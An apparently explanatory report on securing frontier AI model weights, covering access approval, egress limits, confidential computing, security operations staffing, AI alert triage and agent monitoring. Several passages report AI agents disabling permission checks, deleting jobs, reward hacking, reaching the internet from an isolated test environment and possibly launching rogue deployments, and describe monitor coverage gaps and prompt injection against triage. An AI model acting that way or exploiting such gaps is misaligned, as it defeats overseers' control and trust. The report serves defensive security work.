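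Research into how a model works internally is harder to do without direct access to the weights. It needs measurements from inside the model's calculation, and an interface that returned enough of them could reveal a lot about the weights. The developer can limit which measurements the interface returns and how many. A few engineers will still need direct access when something breaks.

The interface can also have flaws. RAND's list of attacks includes prompts that make the machine run an attacker's code, and model extraction, in which the attacker works out weights from the model's answers. An interface that accepts fewer requests leaves less to attack and check.

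A hardened interface protects the weight file but does not prevent unauthorized use of the model. According to ai.rud.is, contractors at data-labeling companies exploited a flaw in a data collection platform in April 2026 to get a key to Anthropic's models. They could query Mythos Preview, which was not available to the public, for about two weeks. Anthropic shut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and reported that nobody had reached the weights.

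### Requiring a second person

Multi-party authorization prevents the few people who need direct access to the weights from opening them alone. Anthropic recommended this in 2023, comparing it to a vault that two people with two keys must open together. Nobody should have permanent access to the most important systems. An employee who needs access asks a coworker for it, gives a business reason and receives it for a limited time.

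By May 2025, Anthropic had automated the process for granting access to model weights. The employee logs in with a physical security key and writes a justification. A second person approves the request when it is made, and the permission expires automatically.

Suppose 40 people can request or approve access, and an attacker has an independent 1 percent chance per year of taking over each person's account. If any one of them can act alone, the attacker has about a 33 percent chance of getting in within a year. If two must agree, the attacker needs at least two accounts, and the chance falls to about 6 percent. If two must agree and the group has only 10 people, it falls to about 0.4 percent. Shortening the access list cuts the risk by a larger factor when the company also requires a second person.

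These numbers assume that the approver reads the request. Someone who approves 30 requests a day may stop checking them, and then a single stolen account is enough to get access. The attacker could also wait for the account's owner to make a real request, then use the session once a coworker approves it. Requiring a second person's approval also makes theft by a single employee harder, but two employees working together could still steal the weights.

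The approval also covers whatever runs under the employee's login, including AI agents. ai.rud.is describes an incident from the August report in which an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start more agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic thinks this was a mistake but has no monitoring records to confirm it. A company should therefore approve an agent's permissions separately from those of the person who starts it.

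Anyone who can change the approval system's code could use that access to bypass approval. Anthropic requires extra review for some changes to the code that runs its security systems, names a team responsible for each critical part, and requires a cryptographic signature on each change. Claude helps to review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files. This saves time, but the check is weaker if Claude also wrote the change, because it may miss its own errors.

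### Approved software and stolen logins

Each employee's laptop is a possible route to the weights. Anthropic allows only approved programs to run on these devices, so a malicious attachment cannot start even if an employee opens it. Anthropic claims only that this blocks "less sophisticated malware", since an attacker can still exploit a flaw in an approved program or use a legitimate tool that runs scripts. The company also has to approve new software quickly, or researchers will ask for exceptions.

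The login controls work best together. A hardware key responds only to the real site, so it won't work on an attacker's fake login page. If the attacker instead steals a token, a small file that proves someone has already logged in, the network source rules reject it when it comes from an unknown location. An attacker inside an approved network can use a privileged account's token for at most an hour before the account has to log in again.

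Checks on the key, device and location do little to stop an attacker who controls an approved laptop while its owner is working, because all three are genuine. The rule that only approved software can run has to keep the attacker off the laptop, and the second person reviewing a request has to notice if it makes no sense.

### How long it takes to copy the weights

Egress limits cap how much data can leave the protected environment in a given time, and they still work after the other controls have failed. The time a thief needs to steal a file is its size divided by the fastest rate at which data can leave undetected.

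A model with one trillion weights at two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes. At 1 megabyte per second, a thief would need about 23 days to copy it, or about 2.3 days if they could compress the file to a tenth of its size.

| Amount the thief has to send | At 0.1 MB per second | At 1 MB per second | At 10 MB per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 terabytes | 231 days | 23 days | 2.3 days |
| 200 gigabytes (10 times smaller) | 23 days | 2.3 days | 5.6 hours |
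| 20 gigabytes (100 times smaller) | 2.3 days | 5.6 hours | 33 minutes |

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) found in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that attackers could make weights 16 to 100 times smaller with little loss of quality, which would cut the time needed to send them out from months to days. The developer should base its limit on outbound data on the smallest file that would still be useful to a thief, and leave a margin for better compression. If it wants at least 30 days to notice a theft, the limit for the full 2 terabytes is about 770 kilobytes per second. For a file 100 times smaller, the limit is 7.7 kilobytes per second, which is too slow for most working systems.

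The extra time is useful only if someone notices the theft. Suppose the security team has a 5 percent chance each day of spotting the copying. A thief who needs 23 days has about a 31 percent chance of finishing unnoticed, compared with about 89 percent for one who needs 2.3 days. A developer that cannot lower its limit any further can still reduce the thief's chance of finishing unnoticed by improving detection.

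The limit also has to apply to the whole environment. If 50 machines can each send 1 megabyte per second, a thief who controls all of them can take the 2 terabytes in about 11 hours. A strict limit in one data center doesn't help if another holds the same weights under a looser limit. Engineers should test the limit by trying to send out a large harmless file, because settings can be wrong, as Anthropic learned in 2026 when its models reached the internet from a test environment that was supposed to have no connection.

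In 2025 Anthropic called its egress limits preliminary and more experimental than its other controls. To set them up, the company had to learn how data left its systems, which also helped its security team detect attacks. It expected the limits eventually to be low enough that a thief who had broken through most other defenses would still find it very difficult to finish before being detected. By February 2026, Anthropic claimed only that the limits made large copies slower and easier to detect. It did not publish the limits, so outsiders cannot calculate how long stealing Claude's weights would take.

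### What changes when a model serves customers

A training cluster needs to send out very little data, so its egress limit can be strict, but a public service has to send out data all day. A service that answers a billion requests a day with 500 tokens each, at about four bytes per token, sends out about 2 terabytes of text daily, as much data as the entire weight file. Limiting its total output to 1 megabyte per second would block more than 95 percent of the answers.

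A thief could try to hide stolen data among the answers. If 1 percent of this traffic were stolen data, the full file would take 100 days to leave and a file ten times smaller would take 10 days. The developer therefore has to check the traffic's content as well as its volume.

Anthropic is working on one such check, which it calls inference verification. By October 2026, it had a prototype running on its live service to check whether outputs come from a specific set of weights. It had also begun to sign all its internal token traffic, which had caught one rare, harmless error. Inference verification could expose stolen data disguised as an answer, because the model would not have produced that text. It would not detect distillation, because the model did produce the answers being collected.

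Serving customers also requires many copies of the weights. If a company runs a model on 100,000 chips and spreads each copy over 32 of them, it has 3,125 copies in use. Servers start and stop as demand changes, and no human can approve each one that loads the model. The software that loads the weights therefore needs permanent permission to do so, and the second person has to approve changes to that software instead.

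Many of these machines belong to other companies. Anthropic offers its main models directly and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It requires outside partners to have equivalent protections, including restricted access, activity logs, and approval before anyone deploys a model. But it doesn't run those data centers, and their staff may have physical access to the machines. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic warned in August that its attack surface was growing as it added computing power from providers whose security varied.

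Running its own data centers would give Anthropic more control but also more infrastructure to protect. In October, Anthropic added goals for the physical security of data centers and the security of the basic systems on its machines because it was building more of its own infrastructure. It aims to complete most of its listed security improvements by July 2027.

### Confidential computing

Confidential computing keeps data encrypted in memory while a machine uses it, which encryption at rest and in transit does not do. The processor sets aside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, and decrypts the data only inside it. The machine's administrators and the rest of the machine, including the operating system, can access only encrypted data.

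A developer could use it to run a model on a cloud provider's machine as follows.

1. The machine starts the approved software inside the protected area.
2. The hardware produces a signed statement of which software is running, a process called attestation.
3. The developer's key system checks the statement and releases the decryption key only if the software is on its approved list.
4. The protected area decrypts the weights, runs the model and encrypts each answer before it leaves.

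Confidential computing lets the provider's staff operate the machine without being able to read the weights. Customers can also check that only approved software handles their data. Experts interviewed for *AI Security Priorities* ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among ways to improve AI security, and a tamper-proof hardware module for storing weights eighth.

The protection depends on the approved software. If that software has a flaw that lets a customer read the weights, the protected area will still run it. An attacker who gets a malicious update onto the approved list also receives the key. The chip itself may also be a weak point, since RAND's attack routes include breaking into protected hardware and reading secrets from a device's stray signals.

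The technology is also hard to use at the scale of a frontier model. *AI Security Priorities* describes a substantial gap between demonstrations and working systems. Chips from different makers have no common attestation standard, so a developer that uses several clouds has to build a separate check for each. Developers also have to manage keys for thousands of machines and measure how much the encryption slows them down. Microsoft is working on these problems with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic.

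Keeping the cloud provider from seeing inside a protected area can also limit what the developer's own security team can see. If an attacker gets in, investigators may be unable to tell what happened. The developer has to decide in advance which records the software will send out, and those records must not reveal weights or customer data.

Most work on confidential computing so far has focused on running finished models, with much less on training them. Training involves large groups of machines that constantly exchange data, and researchers often need to see why a run is going wrong. A new model is therefore likely to have less of this protection before its release, when a thief could not yet get its abilities through the public service. During that period, the developer has to rely more on keeping few copies, requiring a second person to approve access, and setting strict egress limits,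 all of which are easier before the model has customers.

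## Watching and responding around the clock

Egress limits slow a theft, but someone still has to notice it and stop the transfer. This is the job of the security operations center (SOC), the team that watches a company's systems for attacks and responds to them. A company that watches only during office hours, 40 of the 168 hours in a week, leaves its systems unattended 76 percent of the time, and an attacker can wait until Friday evening to start.

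### From a log entry to a repaired system

Suppose that at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, a researcher's account opens a late checkpoint of a model she doesn't work on. The security operations center (SOC) handles this event in seven steps.

1. **Collect logs.** Every login, file access, transfer and command leaves a record. The SOC copies these records to a central store, often called a SIEM (security information and event management system). Ordinary administrators can't change the copies, because an intruder with an administrator's account would try to delete them.
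2. **Detect.** Software compares the records with fixed rules and with each account's usual behavior. This account has never opened the checkpoint before, so the software raises an alert.
3. **Sort alerts.** An analyst decides within minutes whether the alert is harmless, urgent or unclear. Security teams call this triage. A file of model weights goes to the top of the list.
4. **Investigate.** The analyst checks who approved the access, which device the account used and what else it did that night, then phones the researcher. She was asleep.
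5. **Contain.** The analyst ends the account's sessions, disconnects the laptop and blocks transfers from the storage system.
6. **Recover.** Engineers replace every password and key the intruder could have seen, rebuild the affected machines and check that nobody has altered the weights or the training data.
7. **Learn.** The team works out how the intruder got in, closes that route, adds a detection rule and updates the threat model.

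The SOC often has to contain an attack before it is sure there is one. An analyst on the night shift therefore needs written authority to end sessions and disconnect machines without waking an executive. Stopping a large training run is a harder decision because it costs more. Suppose a run costs $1 million a day and losing the weights would cost the company $1 billion. An hour's pause would cost about $42,000, so it would be worthwhile if it had more than about a 1 in 24,000 chance of preventing the theft. One pause is easy to justify, but dozens of false alarms a week would add up to long delays, and researchers would push to weaken the rule for pausing runs.

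Recovery is unusual at an AI developer because an attacker may have tampered with a model that is still in training. The developer then has to resume training from a clean checkpoint. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training and resumed from an earlier checkpoint, though no attacker was involved. The model had begun to show signs of reward hacking (earning rewards in training without doing the task). If sabotage goes unnoticed for a month, the developer could lose a month of training. The developer also needs to have kept a checkpoint from before the attack, which conflicts with the advice to delete old copies that a thief might take. Keeping a few encrypted checkpoints at planned intervals is a reasonable compromise.

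An intruder who can read a company's internal chat can also follow the investigation. Anthropic considered a similar problem in its April 2026 risk update, that an AI model might tamper with the response to its own misbehavior. Anthropic noted that its investigators do some of their work in person and could switch to another messaging service. A security operations center should set up a backup messaging service before an incident.

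Because some intruders will get past every detection rule, the Frontier Model Forum recommends compromise assessments, in which independent reviewers look for signs that someone is already inside. It also recommends testing the response plan regularly.

### The signals that matter most

An AI developer's security operations center (SOC) looks for malware and stolen passwords, as any other company's does. It also has to watch the systems that hold, train and run models.

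| Signal | What it could mean | A common innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| An account opens or copies model weights | Theft | A researcher starting an approved experiment |
| A protected system sends out more data than usual, or sends it somewhere new | Exfiltration | A new backup location |
| Someone changes a training job's data, code or settings without review | Sabotage | An engineer rescuing a failed run overnight |
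| An internal AI agent uses a credential or system that its task doesn't require | A hijacked or reckless agent | Badly written instructions |
| A key calls a model that its owner's work doesn't involve | Stolen or shared access | A new project missing from the records |
| A system stops sending logs | An intruder hiding, or broken monitoring | A software update |

Each signal has innocent causes, so combinations are more informative. A researcher who opens the weights is doing her job, but if her machine then contacts an unfamiliar server, the analyst should act at once.

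AI agents make some older signals less useful. Activity at 3 a.m. used to be suspicious, but agents work all night. An agent may also use an employee's login, so the logs have to show whether the agent or the employee took each action. Clinton (2026), Anthropic's deputy chief of information security, argues in *Zero risk isn't the job* that an agent that drifts from its user's intentions looks exactly like an insider attack. Clinton recommends sending every agent action to the central system that analysts already use, labeled separately from the user's own actions. The SOC also needs ways to stop agents. It might cut off one dangerous operation, one group of users or every agent in the company, and it should decide in advance when to take each step.

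Missing logs are easy to overlook because they look like a day with no incidents. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes an example from Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that stop models from helping to make biological weapons did not work on the platforms where outside contractors rate and test Claude. About 50,000 people had access. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the record of what the filters would have blocked.

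Anthropic later had a Claude model read every user message in the 133 million exchanges. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the model, and staff who read those 62 found no clearly concerning misuse. Judging by this result, working filters would probably have produced hundreds of flags over the 11 months, so an alert for a count that stayed at zero could have exposed the fault within days. Anthropic concluded that other problems of this kind were more likely to exist than it had thought.

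### Fifteen people for three seats

Staffing one SOC seat around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week. A person on a 40-hour week provides about 33.6 hours after leave, illness and training, so one seat needs five people and three seats need 15.

Even 15 people is a little low. If each of the three daily shifts overlaps the next by half an hour for a handover, each seat requires another 10.5 hours of staff time a week, and covering three seats takes 16 people. When someone leaves a team of 15, the other 14 each have to work about 2.4 extra hours a week until a replacement is ready.

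Two seats are a sensible minimum for systems that hold frontier weights, even at night and at a smaller company. Filling them around the clock takes ten people. One person working alone can't satisfy a rule that requires two people for sensitive actions, and nobody would be watching that person.

| Arrangement | Staff for three seats | For | Against | Access required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night shifts at one site | 15 | Analysts know the systems and one another | Tired people make mistakes, and night work is hard to recruit for | Logs and emergency powers stay in one place |
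| Teams in three time zones | 15, five at each site | Everyone works during the day | Work changes hands between countries three times a day, and each team is small | The same powers in three countries, under three legal systems |
| Daytime team with on-call cover | 4, plus engineers who take turns on call | Cheap, and specialists handle the serious cases | Nobody looks at unclear alerts until morning | Powerful remote access from people's homes |
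| Outsourced monitoring | A few people to manage the contract | Quick to start, and the provider learns from attacks on other clients | The provider doesn't know what is normal at an AI developer | An outside company reads the logs and may control machines |

On-call cover depends on software to decide which alerts are worth waking someone for. An attacker who sets off only moderate alerts has until morning before anyone responds. Even after a serious alert, an engineer might need 20 minutes to wake up and log in and another 40 to understand the situation. That hour is a third of the three hours one criminal group took to go from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems. Stricter security also makes on-call cover harder, because RAND's strictest level for protecting algorithmic insights bans remote work.

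Outsourcing monitoring makes another company's employees insiders, and attackers can reach the developer's systems through their laptops. A provider that can only read logs is less dangerous than one that can also disconnect machines or reset accounts, but it responds more slowly in an emergency because it has to find someone at the developer to act.

A developer can split the monitoring, with an outside provider watching email and office laptops and its own employees watching the systems that hold and train models. At least two of those employees would be on duty at all times, with specialists in model training, cloud systems and law on call. This limits the most sensitive access to a small group without requiring every kind of expert to work nights.

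### A thousand false alarms a day

Too many false alerts can overwhelm even a larger team. Suppose a company records ten million events a day and its rules wrongly flag 0.01 percent of them. Checking the resulting 1,000 false alerts at ten minutes each would take about 167 analyst hours. Three seats staffed around the clock provide 72 hours a day, enough to check only 432 alerts. Checking all 1,000 would take seven seats, or 35 people, and investigating real attacks would require additional staff time.

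If four more alerts that day are real, an analyst would have to open about 250 to find one of them. People who rarely find anything stop looking closely. In February 2026, Anthropic reported this problem among employees who approve commands written by its coding agent. Their reviews appeared weak against even simple attempts to make a harmful command look relevant, probably because almost every command they saw was harmless.

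The company can tune its rules by finding out which ones cause the most false alerts and making them more specific. For example, a rule about large transfers might go off every night when the backup system runs. An analyst could exclude the backup account's transfers to its usual destination during its usual hours. Excluding the account altogether would be a mistake, because an attacker who stole its credentials could then copy anything without setting off the rule.

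AI triage goes further by examining each alert before a person sees it. The table is based on three assumptions. Tuning removes 600 false alerts a day without losing any real ones. The AI system then dismisses 95 percent of the remaining false alerts and, by mistake, 5 percent of the real ones. Analysts open alerts in random order.

| Method | False alerts left | Hours to check them | Real alerts that analysts open, out of four |
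|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 1,000 | 167 | 1.7 |
| Tuning | 400 | 67 | 4 |
| Tuning and AI triage | 20 | 3.3 | 3.8 |

With tuning alone, analysts in three seats can open every alert, but they have less than five combined hours a day left to investigate what they find. AI triage raises that to more than 68 hours. With it, the company misses a real alert about every five days, which is a reasonable tradeoff for having time to deal with the others.

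This comparison treats mistakes as random. That fits overloaded analysts, who skip alerts unpredictably, but an AI system may make the same mistake each time, so an attacker who discovers what it dismisses can exploit that mistake repeatedly.

### What AI triage adds and what it puts at risk

Anthropic built CLUE, a triage system that runs on Claude. When an alert arrives, CLUE searches chat messages, internal documents, code and logs for context. It labels the alert as a false positive, a real problem, malicious or expected behavior, and adds a confidence score. Anthropic (2026) reports that false positives fell from about one in three alerts to 7 percent, and that investigations that used to take hours now take three to four minutes. For example, checking whether three contractors had opened documents they shouldn't have would have taken at least half a day by hand.

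In 30 days, CLUE did work that Anthropic estimates would have taken people 1,870 hours. That would take about 13 analysts working 33.6 hours a week each, nearly enough to staff three seats around the clock. CLUE also checks weak signals that nobody previously had time to examine.

These figures come from a company that sells the model and, more importantly, they don't show how many real attacks the system misses. A system can lower its false positive rate by dismissing more alerts, including real ones. Anthropic acknowledges that accuracy is harder to measure than speed, and that it is still working out how often Claude catches things analysts miss and how often analysts catch things Claude misses. There is good evidence that AI triage saves time, but only weak evidence that it finds as many attacks as analysts do.

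A company can check whether the AI system is dismissing real attacks by having people read a random sample of the dismissed alerts, but this is slow because real attacks are so rare. In the invented example, the system dismisses about 380 alerts a day. If staff read 20 of them each day, they will find a wrongly dismissed attack about once every three months. Adding alerts from staged attacks reveals the system's mistakes much sooner, because the team knows how many of those alerts it should have passed on.

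AI triage also gives attackers something new to manipulate. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system reads, such as a file name or an error message, and the system follows them. An intruder could also mislead the triage system without hidden instructions. CLUE can check chat messages to see whether a team has planned maintenance, so someone using a stolen account could announce maintenance before starting the attack. The triage system should give little weight to claims that an attacker could have written, and look for confirmation elsewhere, such as a change request that a second person approved.

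A useful triage system also needs to read a lot of data, perhaps from every compartment in the company. An intruder who took over the system could search all of that data in minutes. Read-only access would prevent the intruder from using the system to change anything, but not from reading secrets. If the same model does the company's work and checks the alerts, a single flaw could cause it both to misbehave and to fail to report the misbehavior.

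An AI system may also do more after an upgrade than its owners expected. Anthropic has an agent that helps on-call staff with security incidents at night by reading logs, posting in the company's chat and drafting a report. In November 2025 the security team moved it to a newer Claude model and changed nothing else. During an incident, the agent found the cause before the responsible person arrived, then asked another AI agent in the chat to write a fix. A person reviewed the fix before it took effect. Clinton concludes that a company should limit an agent's access and actions rather than rely on what the current model seems unable to do. The outcome supports this, because the company already required human review for code changes. An agent that took the same initiative with permission to edit live systems could have destroyed evidence or made the outage worse.

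### The contractors' key in April 2026

The contractors who obtained a key to Anthropic's models in April 2026 had access for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, their access included Mythos Preview without the filters for biological weapons. The Next Web reports that Anthropic learned of the misuse from an outside tip, contained it within 90 minutes and closed the access route the same day.

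Time to detect and time to respond measure how well a SOC did. The first runs from the start of the misuse until the company learns of it, and the second runs from then until the company has contained it. In this case, Mythos Preview was exposed for about 336 hours, and the response took 1.5 hours. Noticing the misuse within a day would have shortened the exposure by almost two weeks, while responding twice as fast would have shortened it by 45 minutes.

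Anthropic responded quickly, but its own monitoring did not detect the contractors' access. According to ai.rud.is, the access ran through a vendor's systems rather than the usual public service, which may be why the normal checks missed it. A simple rule might have caught it, since the company knew which models each labeling project was supposed to use.

Press reports from the same month probably describe the same case. On April 21, Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos since the day Anthropic announced its limited release. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), they got in with the credentials of a forum member who worked for a contractor. Anthropic said it had no sign that the activity had spread beyond the vendor. The accounts differ on how the users got in, and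 neither confirms that the cases are the same. If they are, forum members knew about the misuse long before the SOC did.

A company should report both times, because "contained within 90 minutes" alone gives too good an impression. It should also say who found each incident. Average detection times also make a company's defenses look better than they are, because they include only attacks that someone eventually discovered. Even so, the known times are often long. Clinton cites a 2026 Ponemon Institute report in which organizations took an average of 67 days to contain an insider incident.

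Each target time should depend on how quickly the attack does damage. If egress limits make copying the weights take 23 days, detecting the theft on the second day leaves about three weeks to stop it. An AI agent breaking into another company's servers can do damage within hours, so a daily review of its logs is too slow.

### Recording everything that matters

By January 1, 2027, Anthropic aims to reach what it calls an "eyes on everything" state, in which it has central records of all its critical AI development work and uses AI to search them for security threats and concerning behavior by human and AI insiders. Anthropic still listed this goal as unfinished on October 19, 2026. It also aims to automate most or all of the investigation of attacks by the same January date. That project will start with possible cyberattacks by users of some Anthropic products, so it mainly concerns misuse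 by customers.

Anthropic has disclosed how much its monitoring of internal AI agents still needed to improve. In February 2026, an AI supervisor checked at least 10 percent of the code edits made and commands run by Claude Code, the company's coding agent, for more than 90 percent of employees. The supervisor flagged about 10,000 items a week. Software filtered and summarized them, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week, or one for every 500 flagged items. By August, people were reviewing about 50 cases a week.

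The filtering can remove incidents that staff would want to know about. The April risk update describes two incidents in which Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs. The monitor flagged both, but the second stage, which discards 95 percent of what reaches it, did not pass them on. Anthropic thinks this stage missed the deletions because it was screening mainly for the most dangerous kinds of behavior. In a small test, it passed on four of five staged attacks.

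Coverage also depended on where an agent ran. According to ai.rud.is, the main monitor in August checked 25 percent of the important actions by common coding agents, but only 0.2 percent of other internal traffic that showed signs of tool use. If an agent takes 100 actions, the monitor is almost certain to check at least one at the higher rate, but has only about an 18 percent chance of doing so at the lower rate. ai.rud.is also reports that the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of risk from misaligned models all happened in the less closely watched traffic.

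Other activity had no monitoring at all. The monitors for internal agents did not cover reinforcement learning, which had its own checks, or most evaluations. When an unmonitored agent deleted jobs on a sensitive cluster, staff found out only because the jobs had disappeared. thezvi doubts Anthropic's argument that it would notice models behaving badly, because Anthropic missed break-ins by its own models until OpenAI's disclosure. That criticism is fair for the period before August, but Anthropic's argument is stronger where the monitors run, because they catch most staged attacks.

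Anthropic has since filled some of these gaps. By August 31 it had extended its monitoring to most other internal use of agents based on its frontier models. It had also added a classifier that detects when a model under test tries to escape its environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet, then immediately blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Monitoring can still fail if people wrongly dismiss its warnings. Earlier in the year, monitors flagged faulty training environments, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed the flags as false positives, and the environments stayed in use. Anthropic is tightening the rules for dismissing flags.

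Complete logs let a company search past activity, as Anthropic did with the 133 million contractor exchanges, but they don't stop an attack in progress. Judging whether Anthropic meets its January goal requires knowing what share of activity it records, what share a monitor checks in time to intervene, how long it keeps the records, and what it counts as critical. A list that left out contractors' platforms or outside testing companies would have missed the worst lapses of 2026.

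Keeping customer data longer helps detect attacks whose individual requests look harmless. Anthropic is moving toward keeping customers' data for 30 days on its most capable models, partly so that it can connect such requests. It has already used this method to catch attackers who were using stolen customer accounts. Some customers chose Anthropic's services on the condition that it kept none of their data, so the change reduces their privacy.

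A central record of everything would also be one of the most valuable targets in the company. It could contain research secrets from every compartment and show which employees had spoken to a regulator. The company therefore needs to restrict both searches and file access, record each search, and have someone outside the SOC review the analysts' searches.

### What OpenAI, Google and others disclose

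OpenAI has published the clearest rule for stopping work. Its detectors check a model's internal activity at every token the model produces and pass suspicious cases to more powerful AI investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects something concerning. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

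The rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, which helps at 3 a.m. when nobody is sure what is happening. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* describes the pause as a requirement, but OpenAI calls it "expected", which leaves some room for judgment. The two periods together allow up to an hour. Neither begins until the monitoring detects something, so the rule doesn't help with attacks that the monitoring misses. In July, OpenAI's agents were running code on Hugging Face's servers at least eight days before the company's monitoring raised an alert.

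OpenAI's monitoring also used to miss some of the training and other work in which models used tools, as it focused on internal use of frontier models and on frontier training runs. Since August, the company has required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for models at least as capable as its Sol model. For Astra, monitoring covers every use with tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power needed for the work it covers. At that rate, a company using 50,000 chips for such work would need another 10,000 to monitor it.

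OpenAI says less about its human analysts. An OpenAI statement on cyber resilience mentions detection and response systems, a threat intelligence program and an insider-risk program. OpenAI has also advertised for an engineer to automate investigations, tune detection rules and work with legal and human resources on insider threats. Both are evidence that these functions exist, but not that they work well or that someone is always on duty, though OpenAI's 2025 framework lists round-the-clock monitoring among its practices for High models.

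For METR's pilot assessment, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the nonprofit confidential information about how they used AI internally and monitored it. METR concluded that the companies' own AI agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", meaning groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It did not think the agents could have made these deployments hard to detect and shut down, but it expected that to become easier for them within months.

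The pilot was more independent than earlier outside assessments because the companies had no right to approve the public report. But any company could have withdrawn without anyone knowing, and each could remove or anonymize its own confidential information. METR also left out some unflattering claims that were hard to defend and not central to its findings, partly because it depends on good relations with the companies. It planned a similar exercise for late 2026, which would be more useful if it also reported each company's typical and longest detection times over the past year and the share of incidents its own staff found first. None of the four companies gives these figures in the documents described here.

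## Preparing for attacks by the most capable states

The controls described so far work best against attackers who run short of money, skill or patience. A state that has made one company's model a priority can keep trying for years and combine hacking with bribery, tampered equipment and burglary. To withstand such attacks, a developer needs different buildings, chips and staff, some of which take years to put in place.

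### How a state could reach the weights

With enough zero-days, a state can break through several layers of defense in a row. The developer can make this harder by running less software on the machines that hold the weights. Suppose a state has a 2 percent chance of having a working exploit for any given program. If those machines run 50 programs, the chance that the state can attack at least one is about 64 percent. With five programs, it is about 10 percent.

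A state can also recruit an employee without revealing its identity. RAND points out that a recruiter can pose as anyone and adapt the story to the employee's beliefs. For example, an employee who thinks AI is moving too fast might give files to a recruiter posing as a campaigner for a slowdown. A state can threaten an employee's family, or train its own agents and have them apply for jobs. Background checks may miss both, because the threatened employee was loyal until recently and the planted agent has an ordinary work history.

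Isolating a network doesn't keep out an attacker who can reach the people and equipment that enter it. The Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's nuclear program reached machines inside the Natanz enrichment plant. According to press reports that RAND cites, the attackers set up several front companies to get one mechanic into the plant with a USB device, and attacked five suppliers first.

Physical access creates other risks. An attacker who can touch a machine may be able to freeze its memory chips with liquid nitrogen, which preserves encryption keys long enough to read them. Ordinary criminals break into data centers too. In 2007, thieves overpowered the guard at a Chicago facility, the fourth break-in there in two years.

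RAND's benchmarks become much stricter as the attacker changes from a crime group to a state.

| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the weights are | A few central stores, on machines with no less secure uses | Physically separate systems with a few managed connections | A completely isolated network, or sealed hardware that cannot output the weights |
| Data that can leave | Under one option, staff can run their own code if its yearly output is below 1 percent of the weights' size | Hardware limits on every connection, totaling perhaps 5 percent of the weights' size per year | At most 50 gigabytes a month from the isolated network |
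| Physical access | At least two locked doors or staffed checkpoints | No one or two people can get in without further approval | Several armed guards, frequent device inspections, and nobody works alone |

Better compression has made some of these data limits too loose. For a 2-terabyte model, a limit of 5 percent a year allows 100 gigabytes out, so copying the whole file would take 20 years. A thief who could compress it to 20 gigabytes would need 73 days. The SL5 limit would allow the compressed file out in 12 days, although several people have to approve anything that leaves the network. RAND advises assuming that a useful copy is at least ten times smaller than the original, and preferably allowing a larger margin, but Brown and colleagues reported 100-fold compression in 2026, so a factor of ten is too little.

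The security team also has to grow. At SL3, RAND suggests a team of at least two dozen people or 5 percent of the company's staff, whichever is larger, including one person with direct experience of state attacks. At SL4, it suggests about 100 people, including at least ten with that experience and some who can find zero-days themselves. It also recommends giving the team the power to block product and research decisions. Few people have this background, so a company can't expect to hire them all at short notice.

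### Which defenses take years

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the parts of SL5 that a company can't add at short notice.

| Defense | Why it is slow | What to start early |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings | Sealed walls and shielding against stray signals are hard to add to a finished data center | Choosing sites and writing the requirements into construction plans |
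| Chips | Security features have to be in the design before manufacturing begins | Agreeing on requirements with chip makers |
| Supply chains | The company has to assess its suppliers, and their suppliers, and find alternatives | Listing suppliers by how much damage each could do |
| Vetted staff | Interviews, checks and legal work take time, and the program has to cover existing employees | Deciding which jobs need which level of vetting |

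A company that waits to prepare until its threat model includes top-priority state attacks will already be late. Suppose, hypothetically, that preparing for SL5 costs $300 million and takes three years, and the company sees a one in three chance of needing it by then. If the need arises and it hasn't prepared, it has to either hold back its best model for three years, at a cost of $1 billion a year, or run the model without enough protection. The expected cost of holding the model back is a third of $3 billion, or $1 billion, so preparing is worthwhile even though the company probably won't need SL5.

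Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, wants developers and the US government to build the tools for SL5 without necessarily using all of them at once. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* calls this "optionality". One drawback is that a building designed for today's chips may not suit the next generation. It makes sense to start with work that is useful in most scenarios, such as mapping suppliers and asking chip makers for security features.

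Even a company that starts now may not have enough time. In its roadmap, Anthropic considers it plausible that AI systems could fully automate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027. Thiergart and colleagues wrote their standard mainly for an AI company approaching automated research, but their target for SL5, the strongest protection, is 2028 or 2029. If both dates are right, that protection will arrive at least a year after the models that need it.

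### The SL5 standard

The SL5 Task Force, the nonprofit effort behind the standard, began in March 2025. Its technical group has about 100 people, including security engineers from frontier AI companies, government specialists and data center operators. The US-based Institute for Security and Technology (IST) supports the work. IST's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* lists a roadmap as another of the task force's main products. The task force wants AI companies to be able to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to do so.

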